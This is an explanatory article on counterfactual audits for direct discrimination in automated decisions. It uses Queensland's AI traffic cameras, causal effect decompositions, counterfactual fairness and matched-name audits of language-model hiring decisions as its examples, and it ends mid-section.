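# Counterfactual Audits of Automated Decisions for Direct Discrimination

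## How a camera issues a ticket, and what an audit for discrimination asks

A counterfactual audit tests an automated decision for discrimination. The auditor takes a case, supposes that one attribute of the person or object were different, keeps everything else relevant the same, and works out whether the decision would have changed. For a traffic camera, the auditor asks whether the car would have got a ticket at the same speed on the same road if its driver had been of another race, or its paint another colour.

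Race is a protected attribute, which means that the law forbids basing certain decisions on it. Paint colour is an irrelevant attribute, which means that it has no bearing on whether the driver broke a rule, but no statute protects it. Much the same reasoning applies to both. Paint is the easier example because anyone can picture a repainted car, while philosophers dispute what changing a person's race would mean. If the driver would not have received the ticket with a different race or car colour, the attribute itself affected the decision. When the attribute is protected, this looks like direct discrimination, which is roughly treating someone worse because of that attribute, though a court may require more to find discrimination.

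### Why ticket rates do not settle it

The disparity is the difference between two groups' ticket rates, before accounting for what causes it. It is the obvious first thing to check, but it is a poor guide to discrimination, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women drive past a camera that tickets everyone going more than 10 km/h over the limit. Sixty of the men and thirty of the women are going that fast. Men therefore get tickets at twice the rate of women (6% versus 3%), but no ticket depends on the driver's sex, because changing any one driver's sex while keeping their speed the same would not change the result.

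Suppose a faulty camera tickets grey cars going more than 10 km/h over the limit and red cars going more than 5 km/h over. A thousand of each go past. Forty grey cars are more than 10 over. The drivers of the red cars happen to be more careful, so only twenty are more than 10 over, but another twenty are between 5 and 10 over. The camera tickets 4% of each group. The disparity is therefore zero, even though twenty owners of red cars have tickets they would not have got if their cars had been grey.

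So a disparity can appear even when the attribute has no effect on the decision, and it can be absent when the attribute does have an effect. The racial gaps in real ticket records are ambiguous in the same way.

### Two kinds of camera

A speed camera uses radar, a laser or a pair of sensors in the road to measure a vehicle's speed. The software compares that speed alone with a threshold, usually the limit plus some tolerance. If the speed exceeds the threshold, the camera's photograph of the number plate goes to the enforcement agency, which looks up the registered owner and sends a notice. The car's paint could affect the outcome only by disturbing the speed measurement. The driver's race is not an input to the comparison, so it could matter only at some other point, such as where the agency puts the camera or how an official treats an appeal.

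A camera that looks for phones and unfastened seatbelts works from a photograph of the front seats rather than from such a number. The legal rule can be precise. In Queensland, a driver must not have a mobile phone in the hand or resting on any part of the body, whether or not the phone is on. But the software learned to recognise phones from examples, not from a written rule, and its calculation also includes the pixels that show the driver's skin, sleeves and upholstery. Reading the legal rule therefore can't rule out that a dark sleeve or a particular skin tone affects the result, by hiding a phone or making something else look like one, so an auditor has to test the software.

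### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

The Australian state of Queensland has used cameras of this second kind since July 2021. Acusensus supplies them, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. In August 2026, the company announced that it would continue deploying them, in *Continuing Our Collaborative Work in Queensland to Change Behaviours and Save Lives* (2026).

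The fullest description of how these cameras work is in the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022), by the consultancy IIS Partners. Radar triggers the camera, which takes several high-definition images of every passing vehicle and logs the time, date, place, direction and speed. Image-recognition software inside the camera then checks the images for possible offences. If it finds none, the system deletes the images after a short time. If it finds one, it crops the image to a close-up that does not identify the vehicle and sends it, encrypted, to the vendor's database. A person at the vendor looks at the close-up and either drops the case or forwards it to the government, where two more people check it before a fine is issued. The notice goes to the vehicle's registered operator, who can pay, name another driver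 or go to court.

The Queensland Audit Office, the state's independent auditor, published the counts for 2024 in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). At that time, fixed cameras covered 12 lanes, and there were also 9 portable devices.

| Stage in 2024 | Who or what does the sorting | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment in the camera | Image-recognition software | 208.4 million | – |
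| Review at the vendor | One person | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Review at the Queensland Revenue Office | Two people | 137,000 | about 5% |
| Fines issued | – | 114,000 | about 83% |

That is roughly one fine for every 1,800 assessments. This ratio is not a driver's chance of being fined, because the software can assess the same photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt, so one vehicle can count more than once. The 114,000 fines also include some that the state later withdrew.

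The second row shows that the vendor's staff dropped about nineteen of every twenty cases that the software flagged. The Queensland Audit Office treats this much human review as a safeguard, because people check more of the software's output while its accuracy is still improving. Review does help protect drivers from wrongful fines, but the three rounds of human checking could not catch offences that the software missed, because the other 205.7 million assessments never went to a reviewer at the vendor. If the software were worse at spotting phones against certain clothes or skin, drivers with those clothes or that skin would get fewer fines than others who did the same thing, and the reviewers would have no way of noticing.

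An attribute could also matter in the human stages. Cropping removes the number plate and much of the scene, but it can't remove the hands and lap, which the reviewer has to judge. The state's reviewing software can blur parts of an image. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), a follow-up by the same consultancy, discusses blurring as a way to spare people embarrassment. In principle, blurring could also hide traits that a reviewer doesn't need to see. The revenue office left the function switched off because it was concerned that altered images would undermine confidence in the programme.

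### What the auditors looked at

The 2024 counts aren't broken down by race, sex or any other characteristic of the driver, so they can't show whether the cameras treat groups differently.

The Queensland Audit Office examined whether government departments had adequate procedures for managing the ethical risks of AI, and stated that it did not assess whether the systems themselves were ethical. It found several controls on the cameras: the human reviews, the cropping, weekly checks that the software's results agree with human assessments, quarterly meetings with the vendor about its performance targets, and the right to contest a fine in court. It also found that the transport department had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required since September 2024. The department had relied mainly on privacy impact assessments, and had considered discrimination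 only in those, as one of several topics alongside privacy, data security and accountability. It committed to completing an ethical risk assessment of the cameras by 31 December 2025.

Of the controls, the weekly checks come closest to an audit for discrimination, but they fall well short of one because they measure overall agreement between the software and human reviewers. A system can agree with its reviewers 99% of the time even if most of its errors fall on one group. It can also agree with them because it makes the same mistakes they do.

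The 2022 privacy review by IIS Partners for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads reports no test in which anyone varied skin colour or body weight and checked whether the software's output changed. IIS Partners was satisfied that the software only sorts images by whether they contain things like a phone or a seatbelt, and that race, skin colour, gender, body weight and type of vehicle "are not relevant to the AI". That describes the software's purpose, but a program built only to find phones may still find them more reliably in images of some people than of others. IIS Partners also listed steps against bias, including training the software on reviewers' yes-or-no verdicts on cropped images. Cropping removes some identifying detail, but the software still learns any bias in the verdicts.

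Queensland's privacy regulator, the Office of the Information Commissioner, was less satisfied. It had complained that the Department of Transport and Main Roads' own draft left out the AI and its potential for bias, and in discussions with IIS Partners it still counted discrimination among the remaining risks. The department's 2024 assessment did not pursue this because it considered the camera technology already covered by the 2022 review and therefore out of scope. It did note that nobody had yet done the long-run analysis of reviewers' accuracy that the 2022 review had recommended. The latest published statement about the software itself is therefore a sentence from 2022 about its purpose.

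### A causal diagram of the camera

A causal diagram can describe a proper test, using five letters for the factors in a case and arrows for influence. An arrow from one letter to another means that changing the first factor can change the second even if everything else in the diagram stays the same. The dotted line below means only that two factors are correlated.

```
+.........Z---------+
:         |         |
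:         v         v
A-------->W-------->Y
|                   ^
+-------------------+
```

**A** is the attribute, such as the driver's race or the car's colour. **Y** is 1 if the camera issues a ticket and 0 if it doesn't.

**W** stands for the mediators, the factors that the attribute influences and that in turn influence the decision. For a speed camera, the main mediator is speed. If being male makes people drive faster, then sex affects tickets through speed, along the path from A through W to Y. For a phone camera, W is whether the driver is really holding a phone. This case is harder to audit because the speed camera measures its W, while the phone camera only infers W from the picture, and the audit is testing that inference.

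**Z** stands for the recorded confounders. A confounder influences, or is statistically tied to, one of the factors under study and also influences another, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. One example is the camera's location, which Queensland chooses by crash statistics and practical feasibility. In 2022 IIS Partners warned that people might see unfair targeting if cameras were repeatedly placed in areas with low employment or a large share of one ethnic group. In 2024 it concluded that the way the department chose and rotated sites did not contribute to actual bias. That may well be true of the selection process, but if crash-prone roads run through districts where one group mostly lives, members of that group will pass more cameras and get more tickets, even if the software and the reviewers treat every photograph alike. The camera's log records the location, so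 an auditor can at least compare drivers who passed the same site.

**U** is everything relevant that is not recorded, such as glare on the windscreen, a driver running late, or a taste for fast cars. People who like fast cars may also like red paint, so red cars may go faster on average even though their colour doesn't affect their speed. If nobody records that taste, its effect is easy to mistake for an effect of the colour. U can have any of the arrows that Z has. The diagram leaves U out because people usually disagree about where its arrows go.

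The log for Queensland's cameras has no field for A itself, in this case race. The Queensland Government's public information page, *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, states that the cameras do not capture or analyse biometric data. This is good for privacy, but an auditor who wanted ticket rates by race would have to get data on race from somewhere else.

The long arrow along the bottom, from A straight to Y, is what an audit for direct discrimination is after. The change in the ticket along that arrow, with the mediators held fixed, is the direct effect. What passes through W is the indirect effect, and the part of a disparity that comes from Z or U is the confounded effect (many papers call it "spurious"). Exact formulas for the three need some more machinery, but the idea of a direct effect is already visible if one writes the decision as a function:

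Y = f(A, W, Z, U)

For an ideal speed camera, f is 1 exactly when the speed in W exceeds the threshold for the road in Z. A does not appear in this rule, so there is no bottom arrow. For Queensland's phone cameras, f is a trained image recogniser followed by three people, and nobody can tell by inspecting f whether A makes a difference.

Interventions and counterfactuals are two easily confused ways of asking what A does to Y. An intervention sets a factor from outside. For example, somebody repaints a randomly chosen half of the cars in a city, so that colour no longer depends on the owners' tastes, and compares the ticket rates afterwards. This gives an average effect over many cars. A counterfactual concerns a single case whose outcome is already known. For example, would a red car that got a ticket at 8.14 on Tuesday have got one if it had been grey? The average can hide these individual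 effects. If red paint caused tickets for ten cars and prevented them for ten others, the repainting experiment would show no difference, even though colour had affected twenty outcomes.

Repainting the car could also change W, since people may drive a newly red car faster. The audit's question therefore specifies "at the same speed", which fixes W, and "on the same road", which fixes part of Z. The auditor compares f(red, w, z, u) with f(grey, w, z, u), where w, z and u are the values from Tuesday morning. Only one of these results is on record, because the car went past once, in one colour. An auditor who has the software can get the other by running it again on an altered photograph. An auditor who has only the ticket records must infer it from other cars, which requires assumptions about U.

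## Dividing a gap in ticket rates into direct, indirect and confounded effects

Comparing f(red, w, z, u) with f(grey, w, z, u) shows whether colour directly affected the ticketing decision for one car. Averaging this comparison over many cars gives a direct effect in percentage points. An auditor can then ask how much of the disparity this effect explains, and how much comes from speeds and roads. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, gave a general method for this, the causal explanation formula, which divides any disparity into a direct, an indirect and a confounded effect.

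Older methods divided only the attribute's causal effect into parts, so they had no term for confounding. Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with an imaginary company that hires every applicant with higher education and nobody else, in a society where education makes people less religious. Non-believers get far more of the jobs, but changing an applicant's religion would never change the company's decision. A test that measures only the effects of religion therefore explains none of the gap.

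### The standard fairness model

The formula needs a causal diagram. The usual one has the same shape as the camera diagram above, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) calls it the standard fairness model. W and Z can each stand for a group of factors, and A must not influence anything in Z.

The model is popular partly because it requires little causal detail. An auditor might put the road, the hour and the weather into Z without working out whether the hour influences the weather, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows inside Z and inside W make no difference to the effects for a whole group. The auditor does have to put each factor in the right place and leave out only the right arrows. Each missing arrow is an assumption that an influence does not exist, while an arrow in the diagram allows for an influence that may be zero.

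### A worked example

Suppose a city has grey cars (group 0) and red cars (group 1). A dealer near the city's fast road sells mostly red cars, so 60% of red cars use that road and only 20% of grey cars do. The rest use a slow road. On the slow road, a grey car has a 10% chance of speeding. The fast road adds 10 percentage points. Red paint adds 5 points, because people in this city drive red cars harder. A speeding grey car gets a ticket 80% of the time and a speeding red car 90% of the time, perhaps because red cars photograph more clearly. Only speeding cars get tickets.

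The ticket rates follow from this:

- Of the grey cars, 80% × 10% + 20% × 20% = 12% speed, and 12% × 80% = 9.6% get tickets.
- Of the red cars, 40% × 15% + 60% × 25% = 21% speed, and 21% × 90% = 18.9% get tickets.

The gap in ticket rates between red and grey cars is 9.3 points. Red cars differ from grey ones in the roads they use, how people drive them and how the camera treats them. We can separate the effects of these differences by starting with the grey cars and changing one thing at a time.

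| Whose cars | Colour in the photograph | Driven like a | Speeding | Ticketed | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey-car owners | Grey | Grey car | 12% | 9.6% | – |
| Red-car owners | Grey | Grey car | 16% | 12.8% | +3.2 confounded |
| Red-car owners | Red | Grey car | 16% | 14.4% | +1.6 direct |
| Red-car owners | Red | Red car | 21% | 18.9% | +4.5 indirect |

If the red-car owners had grey cars, they would differ from the grey-car owners only in the roads they drive on. Then 40% × 10% + 60% × 20% = 16% of them would speed, and 80% of those would get tickets. Their ticket rate would be 3.2 points higher than the grey-car owners' rate. Next, suppose the camera photographs the cars as red but the drivers still behave as if the cars were grey. The same 16% speed, but 90% of them now get tickets, which adds 1.6 points. Finally, when the drivers also respond to the red paint,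 21% of them speed, which adds another 4.5 points.

The three effects add up to 9.3 because each step starts at the rate where the previous one ended. So in this city, the camera's different treatment of red cars accounts for about a sixth of the gap.

The effects can also have opposite signs. In the earlier example of a camera with a lower threshold for red cars, the direct effect was +2 points and the red-car drivers' greater care contributed −2, so there was no disparity. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a more extreme case, in which direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each nearly cancelled, leaving a disparity of less than one point. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) includes a small hiring example with a direct effect of one sixth against female candidates and a confounded effect of one sixth in their favour.

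### "A changed, W as it would have been"

The 14.4% in the table is for a situation that never occurs, in which the camera photographs a red car but its driver is going at the speed they would have chosen in a grey one. This is called a nested counterfactual because one counterfactual, the speed the driver would have chosen in a grey car, is inside another, the ticket they would get in a red car at that speed.

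Some notation makes this exact. Write W(0) for whether a driver would speed in a grey car, and W(1) for whether the same driver would speed in a red car. Write Y(1, W(0)) for whether the driver would get a ticket if the car were red and the speed stayed at W(0). Then P[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 1] is the share of group 1 that would get tickets under those conditions, and the effects are:

- Direct effect = P[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 1] − P[Y(0, W(0)) | A = 1]
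- Indirect effect = P[Y(1, W(1)) | A = 1] − P[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 1]
- Confounded effect = P[Y(0, W(0)) | A = 1] − P[Y(0, W(0)) | A = 0]

The direct effect is the difference in ticket rates when only the colour that reaches the camera changes, and the indirect effect is the difference when only the driving changes. The confounded effect is the difference between the groups of owners when colour and driving both stay as they would be for a grey car. Separate notation for the roads is unnecessary because repainting a car does not move it to another road.

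Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves P[Y(1, W(1)) | A = 1] − P[Y(0, W(0)) | A = 0]. Both terms use the cars' actual colours, so this is the difference between the recorded ticket rates for red and grey cars. The terms cancel whatever the numbers are, and however speed and colour combine to produce a ticket.

### Why the order of the steps matters

In the table, the photograph changes before the driving. Reversing that order gives different direct and indirect effects. If red-car owners drove as they do now but the camera photographed their cars as grey, 21% × 80% = 16.8% of them would get tickets. The indirect effect is then 16.8 − 12.8 = 4.0 points, and the direct effect is 18.9 − 16.8 = 2.1 points.

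The half-point that moved comes from tickets that need both causes. Five in every hundred red cars speed only because they are red. The camera tickets an extra 10% of those, also because they are red, and 5% × 10% = 0.5%. These tickets would vanish if the paint stopped affecting either the driving or the camera. They are counted under whichever change comes last. More data would not settle which effect they belong to, because they belong to both. In a linear model, where the influences add up, there are no such tickets and the order makes no difference.

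Zhang and Bareinboim write their formula with the driving changed first. They also measure the direct effect backwards, from red to grey, which puts a minus sign in front of it:

Disparity = confounded effect + indirect effect − direct effect of changing red to grey

In the example this is 3.2 + 4.0 − (−2.1) = 9.3. They also give a version that starts from group 0 and imagines its grey cars turning red. The 1.6 and 4.5 in the example come from Plečko and Bareinboim's split of the attribute's total effect, applied to group 1.

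| Calculation | Direct | Indirect | Confounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-car owners, photograph changed first | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Red-car owners, driving changed first | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Grey-car owners, photograph changed first | 1.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

Every row adds up to 9.3, and all three are correct answers to slightly different questions. The 2.1 seems the most useful for an audit, because an auditor wants to know whether a red car would have got its ticket if it had been grey and gone past at the speed it actually did. The 1.6 is the direct effect at the speeds red-car owners would have driven grey cars, which matters little to someone who got a ticket. An auditor who publishes "the direct effect" as a single number should state which one it is.

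### Controlled and natural direct effects

All three direct effects arise because the camera is 10 points more likely to ticket a speeding red car than a speeding grey one. This difference is a controlled direct effect, which is the change in the decision when A changes and the auditor sets everything else, including W, to the same chosen values for everybody. Each choice of values has its own controlled direct effect. Here, the effect is 10 points for speeding cars and zero for the others, on either road.

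A natural direct effect instead keeps each driver at the speed they would have chosen under one of the colours, and then changes the colour. This turns the 10 points into a share of the gap. About 16% of the red-car owners would speed in grey cars, so holding them at their grey-car speeds gives an effect of 16% × 10 = 1.6 points. Holding them at their red-car speeds gives 2.1 points, since 21% of them speed in red cars. Among grey-car owners, 12% speed, so the effect at their grey-car speeds is 1.2 points. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced natural effects in 2001, defined them for the whole population. If the city had equal numbers of red and grey cars, the effect for the whole population at grey-car speeds would be 1.4 points.

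The controlled effect is easier to measure. A tester can repeatedly drive a red car and a grey car past the camera at 80 km/h and count the tickets. But the result doesn't show how much the camera contributes to the gap in ticket rates. A camera might treat red cars very differently from grey cars at 200 km/h and add nothing to the gap, because nobody drives past that fast.

The natural effect is an average, so it can hide direct effects that cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an imaginary startup that is 20 points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the natural direct effect of sex is zero, even though the startup uses sex in every decision. The direct effect is 3.6 points among female applicants, who are somewhat younger, and the full 20 points among young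 applicants.

If the diagram is right, a nonzero direct effect proves that the attribute influences the decision directly, but a direct effect of zero does not rule this out. An auditor should therefore calculate the effect separately for each road, hour and so on. However, *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that the finer the breakdown, the more likely it is that the effect cannot be calculated from the records alone. Plečko and Bareinboim show that, under the standard fairness model, records are enough to calculate effects by group and by any factor in Z. Records are generally not enough to calculate the effect on a single person.

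### A 14-point gap with no direct effect

The best-known real disparity of this kind comes from admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. The university admitted male applicants at a rate 14 percentage points higher than female applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce the gap with a simple model in which no department considers sex. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments, which admit 80% of their applicants. The rest apply to arts and humanities departments, which admit 10%. Overall, the university admits 45% of the women and 59% of the men. The direct effect of sex is zero, and the entire 14-point gap is an indirect effect through the choice of department.

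They compare this with a rival model in which the department has no effect and the university adds 14 points to every man's chance of admission. The gap is again 14 points, but all of it is direct. A court that saw only the gap could not tell the two universities apart, no matter how many years of admissions data were used to calculate it.

A record of each applicant's department distinguishes the two models. In the first, men and women who apply to the same department have the same chance of admission, while in the rival model men's chance is 14 points higher in every department. (Berkeley had many more than two departments, so the figures in the model are illustrative, but the 14 points come from the real data.) Likewise, an auditor needs the speeds in the camera's log to work out how much of the gap in ticket rates comes from the drivers and how much from the camera.

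### Getting the effects from records

Two of the four ticket rates in the worked example, 12.8% and 14.4%, appear in no record, because nobody has ever seen the city's red cars in grey. An auditor has to borrow from the cars that really are grey. Identification means showing that the borrowing is legitimate: that under stated assumptions, the available data determine the causal quantity. For the direct effect on group 1, Zhang and Bareinboim derive this formula:

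Direct effect = Σ [P(ticket | red, w, z) − P(ticket | grey, w, z)] × P(w | grey, z) × P(z | red)

The sum runs over every combination of speeding status w and road z. For each combination, the auditor takes the difference between the ticket rates of red and grey cars, then multiplies it by the share of grey cars on that road with that speeding status and by the share of red cars that use the road. Cars that aren't speeding contribute nothing in this example. The slow road contributes 10 points × 10% × 40% = 0.4 points, and the fast road contributes 10 points × 20% × 60% = 1.2 points, for a total of 1.6 points. The auditor could get all of these numbers from a log of passing cars.

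The borrowing works only if the grey cars on a road are a reliable guide to what would have happened to the red cars there had they been grey. This condition is called ignorability. It means that, among drivers on the same road, a car's actual colour is unrelated to how its driver would drive, and how the camera would treat them, whether the car were red or grey. It fails if, as in the earlier example, people who like fast cars also like red paint.

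Speeding and ticketing must also share no unrecorded cause. Suppose rain slows drivers and blurs number plates, and nobody records the rain. Even randomly repainting the cars would not solve this, because paint affects who speeds. The speeding red cars and the speeding grey cars might have gone past in different weather, so a difference in their ticket rates could come from the rain.

This division also assumes that colour does not influence the choice of road. If people took the fast road because they had a red car, the road would be a mediator and would belong in W. If that explained the whole difference in road use, the same records would give a direct effect of 1.2 points, an indirect effect of 8.1 points and no confounded effect. The auditor cannot tell from the log alone which assumption is right, and has to know something about how people choose roads.

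Finally, each road must have both red and grey cars, some of each speeding and some not, or the auditor will have no ticket rate to use for the missing combination. When some of these assumptions fail, an auditor may still be able to bound the effects, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does.

### The assumption that joins two worlds

Another assumption is more controversial because it concerns two situations that nobody can observe together. Y(1, W(0)) is the ticket outcome a driver would have in a red car at the speed they would have driven in a grey one. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that we can observe a mediator's value under an attribute only for people who have that attribute. For the driver of a red car, we can observe W(1) but not W(0).

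The formula assumes that, on any given road, drivers who would speed in a grey car are as likely as other drivers to get a ticket when speeding in a red one. If this is false, the direct effect may not be the 1.6 points the formula gives. The 21% of red cars that speed consist of 16% that would also speed if they were grey and 5% that speed only because they are red. If the camera catches all of the 16%, the direct effect is 16% × (100% − 80%) = 3.2 points. If it instead catches all of the 5%, the 16% contribute 18.9 − 5 = 13.9 points to the red cars' ticket rate. They would contribute 12.8 points in grey, so the direct effect is 13.9 − 12.8 = 1.1 points. In both cases, the camera can miss enough of the other speeding red cars to keep the ticket rate for all speeding red cars at 90% on each road, so the log would be the same.

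Repainting cars at random and fixing their speeds would not expose the problem, because each trial shows a driver in only one colour. The assumption is easy to overlook because it is built into the standard fairness model, which treats the unrecorded factors behind speeding as independent of those behind ticketing, both within and across worlds.

Critics doubt that a finding of discrimination should rest on assumptions that no experiment of this kind could refute. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues rely heavily on counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), but they accept that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. They treat the assumptions as conjectures, to be revised if new measurements contradict the model.

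To break the assumption without also creating an ordinary confounder, a trait would have to affect speeding only in grey cars and ticketing only in red ones. This is far-fetched for a speed camera, but less so for a human decision-maker, who might react to a trait in members of one group and ignore it in the other. An auditor with access to the software can often avoid the issue by taking the photograph of a red car at its real speed and changing the colour. This measures the version of the direct effect that came to 2.1 in the example, without guessing how anyone would have driven a grey car.

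### Counterfactual fairness and the red car

The question "Would the decision have been different if the person had belonged to another group?" can also be read more broadly, so that everything that follows from the attribute changes with it. Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness uses this broader reading. It requires that, given everything recorded about a person, the prediction have the same distribution in the actual world and in a world where the person's protected attribute had been different from the start. In the notation above, it compares Y(1, W(1)) with Y(0, W(0)) and never holds W fixed.

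If being male makes people drive faster, a speed camera that measures speed perfectly and ignores everything else is still counterfactually unfair, even though sex has no direct effect on who gets a ticket. Some of the men it tickets would have driven more slowly as women and got no ticket.

Kusner and colleagues also use a red car to explain their definition. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of a certain race like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Race is the attribute in this example, and having a red car is one of its consequences. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges people of that race for a taste unrelated to their driving.

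Kusner and colleagues' remedy is to include each customer's race in the insurer's model. For example, let A be 1 for people of one race and 0 for everyone else, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, and let the redness of the driver's car be X = A + U. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. An insurer that charges by X alone charges this driver 3. If the driver had been of another race, the car's redness and the charge would both have been 2, so the price is counterfactually unfair. An insurer that charges X − A charges 2 either way, because X − A is just the driver's aggressiveness. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear model, an ordinary regression on both race and car colour produces this fair price without further adjustment, while leaving race out can make the price unfair.

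An audit for direct effects gives the opposite result for both prices. If the car's redness is held at 3 and only the driver's race changes, the charge of X − A rises from 2 to 3. Race therefore has a direct effect on that price, but none on the price based on redness alone. Reporting that a system "passed a counterfactual test" tells readers very little unless they also know what the test held fixed.

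Plečko and Bareinboim object that counterfactual fairness can hide direct discrimination. In their example, the women at a company do better work than the men, which should earn them one extra unit of pay, but an executive with an unconscious bias adds one unit to every man's pay. Each employee would earn the same if they were of the other sex, so the pay is counterfactually fair, even though the direct effect of sex is one unit in the men's favour.

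They also object that when there are mediators, nobody can compute counterfactual fairness from records, even with a complete and correct causal diagram. The calculation also needs the equations behind the diagram, which is a much stronger requirement. Kusner and colleagues do ask for a full causal model, and they have a decent reason, because a criterion that constrains only averages would permit a system that treats half of a group much too harshly and the other half much too leniently. They also mention variants that apply the test only along chosen paths, which would let a decision depend on some consequences of the attribute.

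For traffic tickets, the direct effect is the better one to measure because speeding is the offence. A test that lets speed change along with the driver's sex measures whether men and women drive alike. This broader test makes more sense in insurance, where a car's colour matters only as a proxy for something else.

### Scores and thresholds

Many automated decisions are made in two stages. Software calculates a score, such as the probability that a photograph shows a phone, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) warn in *Mind the Gap* that finding no direct effect on the score does not show that the decision has none.

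If the attribute never changed any score, it would never change a decision, because equal scores always lead to equal decisions. But an attribute can change decisions even when its average effect on the score is zero. Suppose 100 drivers are holding phones, and all of them would score 0.6 in light sleeves. In dark sleeves, half would score 0.8 and half 0.4, so the average would still be 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the software flags all 100 drivers in light sleeves and only 50 in dark ones. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags none in light sleeves and 50 in dark ones. The direct effect of dark sleeves is therefore to lower the flag rate by 50 percentage points at the first threshold and raise it by 50 at the second.

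To track this, Plečko and Bareinboim define the margin complement as the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. A driver who scores 0.6 and gets flagged has a margin complement of 0.4. The effect on the decision is then the effect on the score plus the effect on the margin complement, and this holds separately for the direct, indirect and confounded effects. At the 0.5 threshold, dark sleeves don't change the average score, but they change the average margin complement from 0.4 to −0.1, which is the missing 50 points.

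Their own example starts with a small effect instead of none. A company has been hiring 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. It trains a model on these decisions with sex as the only input, so the model gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. The company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100. For any path without a legitimate justification, they therefore require the effect on the score and the effect on the margin complement to be zero separately, so that one can't cancel the other.

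They also applied the method to real records from Broward County, Florida, where courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether people will reoffend. Race had no statistically detectable direct effect on actual reoffending, but it did have a direct effect on the program's score, and applying a threshold of 50% contributed a further direct effect. The COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race. However, the only recorded mediators were juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge, so any influence of race through the program's other questions would count as direct in this analysis.

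## Changing an attribute in the input and running the decision again

An auditor who can submit cases to a decision system can change the attribute in one case, submit both versions and compare the decisions, rather than infer the counterfactual from other people's records. Suppose a traffic agency used a language model to grant or refuse drivers' written appeals against their tickets. An auditor could submit the same letter twice, signed once as Emily Walsh and once as Lakisha Washington, and see whether the decisions differed.

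Economists have long tested employers with matched job applications. Software is easier to test because, with most software, an auditor can submit the same application twice under different names without the first submission affecting the second decision. An employer who received both would become suspicious.

### Counting the changed decisions

The auditor first chooses the cases, then makes a pair of versions of each. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four candidates for each. They made two versions of every candidate, giving 24,024 pairs. Both versions had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen language models read each version separately, with instructions to act as a hiring manager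 and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

Pairs with the same answer for both names add nothing to the gap, so the auditor counts the remaining pairs, separately in each direction. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White-named version in 953 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443:

Gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

The auditor then has to rule out chance. If the names made no difference, the 1,396 changed decisions would split about evenly, with about 698 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even, using the statistic (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two counts. The statistic is about 186 here, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Results for the four candidates who share each advertisement are not independent, so Gao and colleagues also recalculated the gap 2,000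 times from random samples of whole advertisements, which gave a 95% range of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

| Model | Pairs with different answers | Only the White name accepted | Only the Black name accepted | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 (5.8%) | 953 | 443 | 2.1 points for White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,643 (15.2%) | about 1,460 | about 2,180 | 3.0 points for Black names |
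| Gemma-4-31B | 547 (2.3%) | about 190 | about 350 | 0.7 points for Black names |

(The approximate counts follow from the totals and gaps that Gao and colleagues report.)

Changing the name altered 15% of Llama's decisions, but most of the changes cancelled out. The 15% cannot all be attributed to race, because swapping one White man's name for another might also change some decisions, and Gao and colleagues did not compare names of the same race and gender.

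### Random variation

Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same letter can get a different answer on a second try. Gao and colleagues used a setting that removes most of this randomness. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, kept the randomness but gave both versions of a case the same random seed wherever the model accepted one. They also measured how often each model's answer changed on an identical case, which they call the noise floor.

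Decisions can change often even when the same input is run again. Young and Matthews cite a test of a clinical AI agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeat runs, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned controlled drugs. In their own earlier audit, changing a patient's sex altered 9.9% to 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. The tests involved different systems, so the rates can't simply be subtracted, but a change rate of 9.9% may be little more than noise. Random changes go both ways about equally, so they inflate the number of changed decisions much more than the gap in outcomes, and an auditor should report both.

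Rerunning the same cases does not make up for having few of them. Young and Matthews began with six descriptions of patients in pain. If all six showed a difference in the same direction, the probability of that happening by chance would be 2 in 64, or 3.1%. They compared seven groups of patients with White men, which called for a threshold of about 0.7%, so no result from six cases could have met it, however many times they ran the models. Their main evidence comes from another 50 cases, written by a clinician.

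### What the auditor's own assignment achieves

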